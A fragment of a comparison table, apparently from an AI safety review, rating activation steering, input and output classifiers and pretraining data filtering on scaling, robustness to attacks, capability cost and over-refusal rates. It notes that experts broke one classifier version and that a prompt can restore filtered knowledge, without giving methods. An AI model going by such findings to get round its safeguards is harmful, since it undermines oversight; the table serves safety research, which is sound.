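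| Activation steering | No good evidence on robustness | Steering towards refusal helps; steering towards answering hurts | Ranges from slight to severe | Can fall or rise, depending on the method and model |
| Input and output classifiers | Larger classifiers work better; no good evidence on larger guarded models | Strong against many unseen attacks, but experts broke one version | None, because the model's weights don't change | Rare in everyday traffic, more common in sensitive subjects |
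| Pretraining data filtering | More effective with size up to 1.8 billion weights; no good evidence beyond that | Rewording can't recover missing knowledge, but a prompt can supply it | Removes the chosen subject and can harm related ones | No good evidence |
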